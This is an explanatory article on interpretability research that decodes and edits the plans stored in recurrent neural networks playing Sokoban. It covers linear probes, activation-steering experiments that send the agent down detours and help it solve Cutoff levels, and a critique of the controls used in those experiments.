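# Editing plan representations in Sokoban-playing recurrent agents

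## Sokoban, the recurrent agent and how its plans are read

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse and onto marked squares. Artificial intelligence researchers use it to test planning because one careless push can make a level unsolvable many moves before this becomes apparent. Some neural networks that learned the game by trial and error store their planned moves in their internal state, square by square, in the same layout as the board. Two research groups have read these plans and changed them during play to see whether the network would follow the altered plan, abandon it, or find a way around it.

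### Pushing without pulling

The player, which researchers call the agent, moves one square at a time up, down, left or right. When it steps onto a square that holds a box, it pushes the box one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box is in the way, neither the agent nor the box moves. The agent cannot pull boxes. A level is solved once every box is on a target.

In the board below, `#` is a wall, `@` the agent, `B` a box and `T` a target. The box is in row 2, column 2 and the target is in row 3, column 4, counting from the top-left square inside the walls.

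```
######
#@   #
# B  #
#   T#
######
```

To push a box, the agent has to stand on the side opposite the direction of the push. Suppose the agent pushes a box up into row 1. To push it back down, the agent would have to stand above it, but that square is a wall. The box can still slide left and right along row 1, but it can never leave that row, and in a corner it could not move at all. Because the target is in row 3, the level can no longer be solved, though the agent can still move around. An unsolvable position like this is called a deadlock.

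A box against a wall can still reach a target that lies along that wall. Two pushes to the right put the same box against the right-hand wall, in the same column as the target, so one push down finishes the level. Whether a push is safe therefore depends on where the targets are and, in levels with several boxes, on which boxes will block others. In 1997 Joseph Culberson proved that solving Sokoban levels in general is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

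Both groups use puzzles that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released in *boxoban levels*. Every Boxoban level is a 10×10 board with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is wall, so the playable area is 8×8. The "unfiltered" levels come straight from a random generator and are split into 900,000 for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. There are also 500,000 "medium" levels and 3,332 "hard" ones.

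In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used neural networks to select the medium and hard levels. They kept a new level as medium only if a small network that could solve about 95% of the easy levels failed it ten times. For the hard set, they took medium levels that a stronger network had also failed ten times. "Hard" therefore means hard for networks of roughly the kind under study, and the unfiltered set still contains a few difficult levels.

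### The network

The same 2019 paper introduced the network, called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It is model-free, meaning it learns from reward alone and has no built-in model of how a move changes the game. The relevant version, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and runs each three times before every move.

A recurrent layer carries numbers over from one computation to the next. In an LSTM, a common type of recurrent layer, there are two sets of them, the cell state $c$, which serves as memory, and the hidden state $h$, which the layer passes on. A ConvLSTM arranges both as grids with one position for each board square, and in these agents each position holds 32 numbers, one per channel. The layer computes four further grids, called gates, and updates its memory by the usual LSTM rule:

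$$c' = f \odot c + i \odot j, \qquad h' = o \odot \tanh(c')$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The gate $f$ sets how much old memory the layer keeps, $i$ and $j$ together set what it adds, and $o$ sets how much of the result it passes on. The gates at each square depend on the 3×3 patch around it, and the weights are the same at every square.

One move then goes like this:

1. An encoder, a short stack of convolutional layers, turns the board into a grid of numbers $e_t$.
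2. The bottom layer updates its two grids from $e_t$, from its own previous state and from the top layer's last output. The middle layer does the same with $e_t$ and the bottom layer's fresh output, and the top layer with $e_t$ and the middle layer's. One such pass is a tick.
3. The network runs two more ticks with the same weights and the same $e_t$, which makes nine layer updates in all.
4. An output head, a small fully connected network, turns the top layer's hidden state into a score for each possible move and an estimate of the reward still to come. The trained agent makes the move with the highest score.

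The grids then carry over to the next move. If $s$ stands for all six of them and $F$ for one tick, the whole computation is

$$s_t = F(F(F(s_{t-1}, e_t), e_t), e_t)$$

The encoded board $e_t$ appears inside every bracket, so every layer receives it on each tick. An edit here means a change to the network's activations or weights, not to the board. After a researcher edits $s$, the next tick feeds in $e_t$ again, which accurately describes every wall and box that the edit ignores.

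Convolution alone carries information only one square further with each layer update. Each layer therefore also receives the average and maximum of its previous output over the whole board, so that distant information arrives sooner. Even so, a long route plausibly takes several ticks to work out, and extra time helps. Guez and colleagues forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the network kept computing while the board stayed the same. With these thinking steps, the DRC agents solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while a simpler LSTM without the grid structure did not improve.

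### Two agents, trained apart

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained one DRC(3,3) agent for *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, and Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Both groups used the 900,000 unfiltered training levels. Both agents received a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level, and a small penalty for each step.

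Bush and colleagues' agent receives an 8×8 symbolic board, in which a code marks each square as one of seven types, such as a wall, an empty floor or a box on a target. It trained for 250 million steps and solves 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels. The agent of Taufeeque and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI receives a 10×10 colour image with one pixel per square. It has 1,285,125 parameters, trained for about 2 billion steps, and solves 99.3% of unseen unfiltered levels and 76.6% of the medium validation levels.

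The two agents also differ slightly in their wiring. In the first agent, as in the original design, the output head receives both the encoded board and the top layer's hidden state, so the board can affect the chosen move without passing through the recurrent layers. In the FAR.AI agent, the head takes the recurrent output as its input.

Agreement between the two agents provides some independent evidence, because the groups trained them separately on different inputs. The evidence is not fully independent, however, because the papers share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, and the FAR.AI group adapted its reading method from the other group's. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies the same FAR.AI network and traces its plan to individual "path channels" of the hidden state.

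### A plan as arrows on squares

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network laid out as a grid like the board would store its plan in the same layout. They defined two labels for every square, the box plan and the agent plan, each of which can be UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT or NEVER. The box plan gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square. The agent plan gives the direction of the agent's own next move there. NEVER means that no such push or move will happen in the rest of the level.

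The small board above is easy to label by hand. One solution takes six moves: down, right, right, up, right, down. The agent steps down beside the box, pushes it right twice, walks round above it and pushes it down onto the target. Writing U, D, L and R for the directions and a dash for NEVER, the labels at the start are:

```
box plan        agent plan
-  -  -  -      D  -  R  D
-  R  R  D      R  R  U  -
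-  -  -  -      -  -  -  -
```

The target is labelled NEVER in the box plan because the box stays there once it arrives. The labels change during play. After the first push to the right, the label on the box's old square changes from RIGHT to NEVER because no box will leave that square again. On a board with more boxes, two may cross the same square in different directions, and the label then gives only the direction of the next push.

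The agent plan above follows Taufeeque and colleagues, who record the direction in which the agent leaves a square, whereas Bush and colleagues record the side from which it arrives. In row 2, column 3, for example, the agent arrives from the left and leaves upwards. The agent's starting square has an arrow under the first definition and NEVER under the second, because the agent does not return to that square. Both groups define the box plan in the same way.

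### Reading the arrows with a linear probe

Only the rest of the episode determines the labels. To test whether the network's activations already contain them beforehand, both groups trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from activations.

A 1×1 probe uses only the numbers stored at one position of the grid. Let $g$ be the 32 cell-state numbers for a square in one layer. The probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, for each class $k$, and computes a score

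$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe predicts the class with the highest score. In an invented example with two channels instead of 32, $g = (3, 1)$ and the weights are $(2, 0)$ for RIGHT, $(0, 2)$ for DOWN and $(-1, 1)$ for NEVER. The scores are 6, 2 and −2, so the probe predicts RIGHT. The actual probe has 160 weights, one for each of the 32 channels in each of the five classes, and uses the same weights for every square. Applying it to all 64 squares gives a map of arrows like the one above.

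A probe this small, limited to one square, cannot solve the puzzle itself. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes of play and tested them on 1,000 others. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board.

Accuracy would overstate how well these probes perform. In the small example, nine of the twelve box labels are NEVER, so a probe that always predicted NEVER would be 75% accurate. The groups report F1 scores instead. For a given class, precision $P$ is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of true cases that the probe finds. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if precision and recall are both high.

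Bush and colleagues' 1×1 box probes reached an F1 of 0.91 to 0.93 for each of the four directions when reading the middle layer's cell state. The control scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Probes for agent directions scored lower, at 0.80 to 0.84 from the top layer. Widening the box probe to a 3×3 patch of the middle layer raised F1 by only about 0.01 to 0.02, which suggests that the information about a square is stored at that square's position.

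Taufeeque and colleagues gave their probes more input, 192 numbers per square from the hidden and cell states of all three layers, and tested them on hard levels. On a scale of 0 to 100, F1 was 86.4 for box directions and 72.3 for agent directions. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The two groups' levels, inputs and scoring differ too much to rank the agents by these figures, but both groups decoded the box plan more accurately than the agent plan. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network plans the box routes first and then the agent's walking. Most of the errors they saw in decoded agent plans occurred where the agent walks without pushing a box.

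The arrows also describe the agent's plan better than an ordered list of moves does. Bush and colleagues trained probes on the entire grid to predict the agent's action up to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the 1×1 probes and still did not beat their control by much. A researcher who wants to edit the plan therefore has to edit it at particular squares on the board, because it seems to have no separate entry for, say, the seventh move.

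### Better plans with more time

If the arrows are a plan under construction, they should improve while the agent stands still. Bush and colleagues forced five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, at the start of 1,000 episodes and decoded both plans after every tick, and F1 rose for both. The box plan decoded from the FAR.AI agent also grew longer and more accurate over the thinking steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps also raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. On the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it otherwise put its first box on a target about four steps too early. This fits the deadlock problem, in which taking the quick reward for one box can make the level unsolvable. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a level that the agent made unsolvable without thinking steps but solved with them.

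The agent gives itself time to think by walking in a circle before it touches a box. Six forced thinking steps remove about three quarters of the circles that otherwise occur in the first few moves. At the start of a circle, the decoded box plan is worse than at comparable moments elsewhere (an F1 of 51 versus 68), but it then improves faster (0.96 points per step versus 0.60).

These F1 scores all measure how closely a decoded plan matches what the agent goes on to do, so a plan that leads into a deadlock scores perfectly if the agent follows it.

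### Why prediction is not enough

A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. It is a separate model, fitted after the network has been trained. Belinkov (2021) argues in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's success shows that the activations correlate with a property, not whether the property affects the network's output.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses a toy network to show that a probe can recover a value the network doesn't use to produce its output. The network takes three numbers, computes the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and a copy of the last, and then outputs the sum of all three. For the input 2, 3, 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first value recovers the sum of 2 and 3 without error. But overwriting that 5 with 50 leaves the output at 9, because the first value's output weight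 is zero, while overwriting the 9 changes the output.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that in larger networks such unused information may be left over from earlier processing. In Sokoban, the agent might choose each push by a quick rule about nearby squares, while the arrows further off are a by-product that no later computation uses. Those arrows would still predict the agent's moves, and they might still improve with thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore require more than prediction. Following earlier work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, they change the activations so that the probe's output changes, then check whether the behaviour changes to match. The simplest such edit adds the probe's weights $w_k$ to the activations at a chosen square, which raises the score for class $k$ there.

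### What an edit can change

If the behaviour does change, it could change in one of several ways, and these would mean very different things.

The route is the squares the agent walks along or pushes a box along. On the small board, the agent can also push the box down first and then right twice, which again takes six moves. An edit that writes DOWN on the box's square and produces this second solution changes the route but not the box or the target.

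The assignment is which box is meant for which target, so a level needs at least two boxes to allow a choice of assignments. Bush and colleagues show that the assignment can change without an edit. In one level, the decoded plan first takes the left-most box to one target, then switches it to another. Because this happens when the agent is solving a level normally, a new assignment after an edit is not evidence of a new purpose.

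The end of a plan is the goal it serves, which in ordinary play is to have every box on a target. An edit would have changed the end if the agent afterwards worked towards a different goal, such as getting a box into a particular corner away from the targets, and found another way there when the first was blocked. The five classes do not represent the end. One can usually recover the assignment by following the arrows from a box to where they stop, but arrows that run into a corner look the same whether the network has made a mistake or the corner is the goal. Evidence that the end has changed therefore has to come from what the agent does when the edited plan is blocked. The two groups differ on a separate question, whether the network searches among rival plans at all.

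How long an edit lasts also matters. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, and used a sustained edit, writing NEVER on squares of the short route at every step. A one-off edit would write NEVER on those squares only once, before the first move. It would then have to survive nine layer updates before every later move, each with the unaltered board as input, whereas a sustained edit is restored even if the network revises its plan. If the agent follows a sustained edit to the end of a level, this shows that the edited squares steer its moves. Only a one-off edit can show whether the network would keep to the altered plan unaided.

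## Pushing the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows steer the agent by editing its cell state in levels with both a short and a long solution, trying to make it take the longer route. If the agent chooses its moves from the arrows, the edit should make it take that route even though the board has not changed.

### Two ways to the same result

In an Agent-Shortcut level, the agent starts away from the region that holds all the boxes and targets, and can walk there by a short route or a long one. In a Box-Shortcut level, three of the four boxes already stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by a short route or a long one. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route in both.

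The agent has good reason to take the shorter route, because its training rewarded speed. Each step carried a penalty of 0.01, and a discount rate of 0.97 made a reward worth 3% less for every step of delay. Eight extra steps add only 0.08 in penalties, but the discount reduces the value of finishing the level by 22%.

Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels of each kind by hand, then rotated and mirrored them to make eight versions of each, or 200 levels per kind. Rotating a level changes which direction vector it requires, for example from RIGHT to DOWN. Each set of 200 levels therefore tests all four direction vectors but contains only 25 different layouts.

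### Adding a probe vector

To write class $j$ on a square, the researchers add the probe's weights for that class to $g$, the square's 32 cell-state numbers in one layer:

$$g' = g + \alpha w_j$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit and equals 1 in the main experiment. The probe's score for each class, $l_k = w_k \cdot g$ before the edit, then becomes

$$l'_k = w_k \cdot (g + \alpha w_j) = l_k + \alpha\,(w_k \cdot w_j)$$

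The chosen class's score always rises, because the added term is $\alpha$ times the squared length of $w_j$. The other scores can go up or down, depending on the sign of the dot product between their weights and $w_j$.

The invented two-channel example from earlier shows both effects. In it, $g = (3, 1)$, and the scores are 6 for RIGHT, 2 for DOWN and −2 for NEVER. Adding the DOWN weights, $(0, 2)$, gives $(3, 3)$, which raises DOWN's score to 6, equal to RIGHT's. At $\alpha = 2$, DOWN scores 10 and RIGHT still scores 6. Adding the NEVER weights, $(-1, 1)$, to the original $g$ gives $(2, 2)$, which raises NEVER from −2 to 0 but also raises DOWN from 2 to 4. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues use a more precise edit that also sets the scores of the unwanted classes to zero.

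The intervention has two parts:

- Along the short route, the researchers add the NEVER vector at every step of the episode.
- At the start of the long route, they add the vector for the direction that leads along it. They stop once the agent has stepped onto that square or, in a Box-Shortcut level, has pushed the box off it.

The researchers edit one layer at a time. They use the vectors from the agent-plan probe in Agent-Shortcut levels and those from the box-plan probe in Box-Shortcut levels.

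Repeating an edit also makes it stronger. At each tick, the gate $f$ keeps only a fraction of the old cell state. If $f$ were 0.8 at an edited square, about half of the added vector would remain after the three ticks of one move ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). If the vector were added again at every move, the total would approach about twice the original vector. This rough calculation leaves out whatever the network writes to the square in response, but it shows why a sustained edit at $\alpha = 1$ can be considerably stronger than the same edit made once.

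### One level with and without the edit

The following board is a small invented level of the Box-Shortcut kind. It leaves out the three boxes that start beside their targets.

```
#######
#@    #
# B   #
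## #  #
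## #  #
##T   #
#######
```

The short solution is to step right and push the box down three times, which takes four moves. The long solution is to push the box right, down the other passage and back along the bottom. This takes twelve moves, seven of them pushes: down, right, right, up, right, down, down, down, right, down, left, left.

In the maps below, `x` marks a square that receives the NEVER vector, and the R in the middle map marks the square that receives the RIGHT vector.

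```
box plan before    edit               box plan after
-  -  -  -  -      .  .  .  .  .      -  -  -  -  -
-  D  -  -  -      .  R  .  .  .      -  R  R  D  -
#  D  #  -  -      #  x  #  .  .      #  -  #  D  -
#  D  #  -  -      #  x  #  .  .      #  -  #  D  -
#  -  -  -  -      #  .  .  .  .      #  -  L  L  -
```

The agent steps down instead of right, which puts it to the left of the box, and then pushes the box. The RIGHT edit ends at that point because the box has left its starting square. The two NEVER squares keep receiving their vector until the level ends.

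The edit wrote only one of the seven arrows in the map on the right, and the network has to supply the other six. Those six are the informative ones, because the same probe supplies the vector for the edit and reads the plan afterwards, so an edited square will tend to show the class the researchers wrote there.

In one of their published examples of the same form, Bush and colleagues add RIGHT at the box and NEVER along the short route, then decode the plan after four steps, with and without the edit. They conclude that the agent behaves differently because it has formed a different plan.

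The timing weakens this evidence a little. In the small level above, the agent pushes the box twice within its first four moves. From there, the long route is a sensible plan even for an unedited agent. Decoding a new plan before the first push would be stronger evidence that the edit changed the plan, which then changed the moves.

### How often the agent took the long way

An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with vectors from randomly initialised, untrained probes. They scaled these vectors to about the same length as those from the trained probes, so that both edits disturbed the network by a similar amount. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the success rate for each set of five probes, trained and random.

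| Levels | Layer edited | Trained vectors (%) | Random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut | bottom | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 |
| Agent-Shortcut | middle | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 |
| Agent-Shortcut | top | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
| Box-Shortcut | bottom | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| Box-Shortcut | middle | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| Box-Shortcut | top | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

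At the top layer, the trained vectors sent the agent along the long route in about 198 of the 200 Agent-Shortcut levels, and the box along the long route in about 161 of the 200 Box-Shortcut levels. At the bottom layer, the box edit worked in only 112 Box-Shortcut levels.

When the agent failed, it might have taken the short route despite the edit, or the edit might have disrupted its play so badly that it never finished the level. The success rates do not separate these cases, so the 19% failure rate at the top layer does not show how often the agent took the short route when it could have followed the longer one.

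### Why random vectors sometimes work

Random vectors have no intended meaning, yet in five of the six conditions they produced the long solution about 30% of the time. The standard deviations are also very large. Bush and colleagues do not explain this, but the design of the experiment suggests an explanation.

The researchers add each random probe's NEVER vector along the short route in all 200 levels. If that vector happens to discourage the agent from using a square, it will do so across many levels. If it has no effect, or the opposite one, it will fail in almost all of them. The results from five random probes are therefore more like five independent samples than a thousand. Success rates of 0, 5, 10, 30 and 94%, for example, would have a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of about 39 points, very close to the result for Agent-Shortcut levels at the top layer.

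Even a random vector has a fair chance of having some effect. In 32 dimensions, two unrelated vectors of equal length typically overlap by about 18% of the maximum, and the overlap is as likely to be positive as negative. About half of all random vectors will therefore raise the NEVER score a little, and adding them repeatedly can increase the effect. The levels also have only two sensible solutions, so anything that steers the agent away from the short route, including simply disrupting the activations along it, leaves the long route as the obvious alternative.

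In five conditions, the trained average is only 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations above the random average, so an unusually effective random probe might come close to a trained one. The exception is the box edit at the top layer, where the gap is about 14 standard deviations. There, the trained vectors sent the box the long way in four levels out of five, while random vectors hardly ever did. This is the strongest evidence in the table that the vector's content matters, not just its size.

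The small spread among the trained probes shows that the result does not depend on one lucky training run, but it should not count as five independent confirmations. All five probes learned from the same data, and fitting a linear probe of this kind has essentially one best solution. Their F1 scores differ by less than 0.001, so they probably supplied nearly the same vectors.

A stricter control would add the trained NEVER vector to squares away from the short route. If the agent then went back to the short route, that would show that the edit's location matters as well as its direction in the 32 dimensions. Another control would add the vector for a wrong class, such as UP, along the short route. A random vector cannot separate these possibilities because it differs from the trained one in every respect.

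### The best layer to read is not the best to edit

In Box-Shortcut levels, the edit worked best at the top layer, where it succeeded in 80.6% of levels, compared with 72.7% at the middle layer. The box probe, however, predicted the four directions best at the middle layer, and its F1 at the top layer was only 0.81 to 0.88. A likely reason for the edit's greater success at the top layer is that the output head reads that layer directly, so the edit passes through less computation before it affects a move.

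Bush and colleagues found larger mismatches in other networks they trained on Sokoban. One of these, DRC(9,1), had nine recurrent layers and ran them once per move. The box edit worked much better at its sixth layer than at its eighth, although the probe was somewhat more accurate at the eighth. They suggest that several layers of this network represent the box plan accurately, but only the sixth causes it to change. If so, the eighth layer is an example of the problem with relying on probes alone.

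The researchers also edited a ResNet, a feedforward network, which here had 24 blocks. Both kinds of edit worked very well when applied after the first block, even though probes read the plan more accurately from later blocks. They suspect that the first block forms an initial plan, which the later blocks refine. A ResNet computes everything afresh from the board at each move, so an edit made at one move can affect the next only through that move's effect on the board.

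For both of these networks, the researchers had to multiply the probe vectors by four. The edits also steered DRC(1,9), a network with one recurrent layer and nine ticks per move, more reliably for agent paths than for box routes. The method therefore works on networks of quite different shapes, but the right layer and strength vary between them.

### Strength, extra squares and the NEVER vectors

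The rates in the table come from the simplest version of the edit, with strength $\alpha = 1$ and a direction vector added to a single square. Bush and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ and added direction vectors to between zero and three squares of the long route.

Very weak and very strong edits both did worse than moderate ones. A weak edit barely changes the scores, while a strong one pushes the activations outside their range in training, where the network's later computations may no longer make sense. Extra direction squares helped when $\alpha$ was low and hurt when it was high. This fits the same explanation, because each extra square adds to the total disturbance, which strengthens a weak edit but pushes the activations even further out of range when the edit is already strong.

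The researchers then left out the NEVER vectors and kept only the direction vectors. Success fell in both kinds of level, but much further in Agent-Shortcut levels. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network plans its own walking largely by avoiding squares marked NEVER, while its box planning depends more on extending a route from the arrows already in place.

A simpler explanation may be that turning back is still quicker after one step along the long path. Suppose the short path to the boxes takes four moves and the long path takes ten. A direction vector steers the agent onto the first square of the long path, and then the direction edit stops. The agent now needs nine more moves if it goes on, but only five if it steps back and takes the short path. Without NEVER vectors to keep it off the short path, an agent that plans well should turn back.

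A pushed box is much harder to bring back. In the small level above, suppose the agent has made its first push to the right. Finishing by the long route now takes ten more moves. The short route also takes ten, because the agent has to walk round the box, push it back to the left, walk to the square above it and push it down three times. After one forced push, the short route is no longer shorter, so the NEVER vectors are hardly needed to steer the agent away from it.

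The published levels need not have such an exact tie, but the difference between walking and pushing is the same in all of them. A direction vector on a box can make a lasting change to the position, whereas one on the agent's path usually adds a step or two. The larger drop in Agent-Shortcut levels could therefore appear even if the network planned both kinds of route the same way. Levels in which the first wrong push was easy to undo would help separate the two explanations.

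The later analysis of the FAR.AI agent suggests how a NEVER vector might work. In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the channels holding the plan take negative values at obstacles. Learned weights carry these values backwards along a planned path and erase its last few steps, so an alternative path can form. If the agent of Bush and colleagues works in a similar way, writing NEVER along the short route would affect its planning much as a wall there would.

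### A longer way to the same end

In terms of the earlier distinction, the edits in successful runs changed the agent's route but not its end. The researchers counted a run as successful only if the agent solved the level, so every successful run ended with all four boxes on targets. The edit changed how the agent walked to the boxes in the Agent-Shortcut levels, and how it pushed one box to a target in the Box-Shortcut levels.

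The scoring could not have detected a change in the agent's goal. If an edit had made the agent try to push a box into a corner, the level would have gone unsolved, and the run would have counted as a failure, just like a run in which the agent got stuck. A high success rate therefore shows that the agent can follow an altered route and still finish the level, but not whether its goal changed in any of the failed runs.

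The experiment also provides only limited evidence of long-range planning. In a Box-Shortcut level, the first push largely determines which route the box takes. An edit that changed only this push could still produce the full long solution if the network then responded normally to the new position. In an Agent-Shortcut level, the NEVER vectors could turn the agent away from the short path whenever it came near. Neither explanation requires the agent to represent the whole long route from the start. The decoded plans suggest that it does represent much of the route, but Bush and colleagues present them as examples and do not count how often the full route appears before the agent commits to it.

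The researchers write only the first arrow of the long route and stop writing it once the agent or the box has passed. The agent has to find the rest of the way itself, including the walks between pushes, and it usually succeeds. This would be hard to explain if the edit merely forced particular moves or scrambled the network.

But the NEVER vectors stay on the short route until the level ends, so the success rates do not show whether the agent would keep to the long route without them.

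Taufeeque and colleagues found that sustained edits could hold the FAR.AI agent to one of two equally good plans. When they forced a worse plan on it and then stopped editing, the agent in most cases worked out a better plan during play and followed that instead. They caution that their edits changed only the current square of the box, target or agent, so the rest of the network's state still conflicted with the new plan. An edit that covers more of the route might last longer, and the FAR.AI group later obtained a longer route from an edit made only once.

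## Supplying a missing step in levels the agent fails

The detour edits made the agent play worse. Bush and colleagues also built levels that the agent loses without edits, and tested whether adding one or two arrows to its plan would let it win.

### The push that seals the corridor

In these "Cutoff" levels, a corridor leads to a box that stands beside a target. A second target lies on the corridor's first square, and another box stands just outside, next to that target. The agent starts one square away from the outer box. Here is a small invented level of this kind:

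```
#########
#   #####
#@ BT BT#
#   #####
#   #####
#########
```

The agent moves right twice and pushes the outer box onto the target at the corridor's mouth. This earns a reward of 1 but makes the level unsolvable, because the box now has walls above and below it and can only move deeper into the corridor. The agent cannot get past it to push the far box onto the last target.

The 18-move solution starts with the same step to the right but continues up, right and down, which pushes the outer box down into row 3 and leaves the corridor open. Three moves to the right then take the agent through the mouth and push the far box onto its target. The agent walks back out, goes around below the outer box, pushes it up, and then pushes it right onto the mouth target.

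The agent's training reward favours the long winning line over the quick push. With the discount rate of 0.97, the winning line is worth about 7 points at the start of this level, and the losing line less than 1. Even if a longer corridor stretched the solution to 40 moves, the reward for finishing would be worth more than 3. An agent that compared the two lines correctly would choose the long one, so a failure here suggests a lack of foresight.

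Bush and colleagues designed 25 Cutoff levels with corridors of various lengths and made 200 by rotating and mirroring them. The agent solved none of the 200 without thinking steps, but solved the vast majority when given enough of them. The FAR.AI agent, which Taufeeque and colleagues call "greedy by default", also places boxes too early on levels it can solve only with thinking steps.

### Longer corridors need more thinking

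A separate experiment suggests what the agent does with the extra time. Bush and colleagues took a few designs of almost the same kind, with the agent starting right beside the outer box, and made four versions of each, with corridors of different lengths. They rotated and mirrored these to produce 80 levels for each corridor length, then counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half the levels at each length.

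| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The paper's text gives the second length as 4, but the experiment had no corridors of that length, so 6 must be meant.

The agent needs one more thinking step, or three ticks, for every four extra squares of corridor, so whatever the network is doing covers a little more than one square per tick. Information can travel through the network faster than this. Convolution ignores walls, and no two squares on an 8×8 board are more than seven apart, counting a diagonal move as one. The network makes nine layer updates before its first move, enough for a signal from the far box to reach the mouth of even the longest corridor, which has to bend to fit on the board. The agent still needs three more thinking steps for that corridor. The delay seems to depend on the distance along the corridor, as it would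 if the network were working through it square by square.

The delay alone does not show that the network is planning a route, because a simple check of which squares are connected would also have to spread along the corridor and would take longer in a long one. The decoded plans give more specific evidence. In five published examples with corridors of length 14, the agent plan after three ticks leads straight into the outer box, which would push it onto the mouth target. During the thinking steps, a path grows backwards from the far box. When it reaches the mouth, the first part of the plan changes to pushing the outer box aside. The agent lost all five levels without thinking steps and won all five with five thinking steps.

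These are selected illustrations, and Bush and colleagues do not count how often the plan changes in this order. But the illustrations suggest that if the agent fails because the path has not yet reached the mouth, a researcher could write the missing piece there.

### One arrow or two

Bush and colleagues tried three edits, using the same method of adding probe vectors to the cell state of one layer:

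- The agent-only edit adds an agent-plan vector at the mouth target, for stepping onto that square from the room. It imitates a path that has already grown back from the far box.
- The box-only edit adds a box-plan vector at the outer box, for a push that clears the mouth. In the small level, this would be DOWN. It supplies the right push directly, so the network no longer needs the path to find it.
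- The combined edit does both.

The researchers repeated each edit at every tick until the agent moved the outer box. They had repeated the detour edits only once per move, so the same strength $\alpha$ can have a larger effect here. On the same rough assumption as before, that a square keeps 0.8 of its cell state at each tick, the total would approach five times the original vector, compared with twice for the detour edits. They tried a range of strengths and, as before, compared five trained probes with five random ones.

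The edits worked. Adding the trained vectors let the agent solve levels that it otherwise needed thinking steps to solve. Success depended on both the edit and the layer:

| Layer edited | Agent-only edit | Box-only edit |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | Highly successful | No better than random vectors |
| Top | Much less successful than box-only | Much more successful than agent-only |

The unedited agent solves none of these levels, so every success must come from some effect of the edit, but that effect need not be a better plan. The edit might only make the agent waste moves. Each wasted move would give the network three more ticks, and the agent might then find the solution as it does with ordinary thinking steps. Random vectors could help in this way too, so "no better than random" does not mean that the edit never worked. Even if trained vectors do better than random ones, delay is not fully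 ruled out, because the trained vectors might be better at causing it. Counting the moves before the first push would help distinguish delay from a better plan. In the small level, an agent that had the right plan from the start would push the box on its fourth move.

### Where one part of the plan corrects another

The agent-only edit is more revealing than the box-only edit. It leaves the box plan unchanged and adds only that the agent will walk through the mouth. To benefit from this, the network has to infer that a box on that square would block the agent and then choose a different push, which the box-only edit already supplies.

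Bush and colleagues suggest this difference arises because the network detects conflicts within its plan at the middle layer, or between the middle and top layers. An agent arrow written into the middle layer would then be included in the conflict check, while one written into the top layer would be added after it. The top layer would still update the box routes, which would explain why the box-only edit works there.

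The network revises conflicting plans in ordinary play. In one level, the plan decoded after the first tick takes a box down a corridor, which would cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the next few ticks, the plan changes to a longer route that keeps the corridor open. In another level, the plan sends two boxes to the same target during the first three ticks, and by the fifth it sends one of them elsewhere. But Bush and colleagues show revisions like these in plans decoded from all three layers, so the layer that detects the conflict cannot be identified from these examples.

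The agent-only edit succeeds at the middle layer, which is good evidence that some later computation turns a planned walk into a different push. It is weaker evidence for a dedicated conflict check, because an edit that needs more processing before it can affect a move should work better when made earlier, whatever that processing is. The box-only edit needs less processing, and it works well at the top layer, which feeds directly into the output head.

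The poor result for the agent-only edit at the top layer is harder to interpret, because the top layer's output goes back to the bottom layer on the next tick. An agent arrow written at the top layer could reach the middle layer this way before the agent first moves. If the middle layer detects conflicts, something must prevent the arrow from having much effect by this path. The signal might fade on the way, or the bottom layer might make little use of that part of the top layer's output. The success rates do not distinguish between these possibilities.

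The box-only result at the middle layer is also puzzling, because box probes read the plan most accurately from this layer and editing it usually worked in the Box-Shortcut levels. One difference is that the Box-Shortcut edit also wrote NEVER along the short route. Another is that in a Cutoff level the outer box is already next to a target, so a single arrow pointing away from it competes with a complete one-push route. The network may discard such an arrow before it reaches the output. That would be a second kind of conflict, in which the network keeps the wrong plan.

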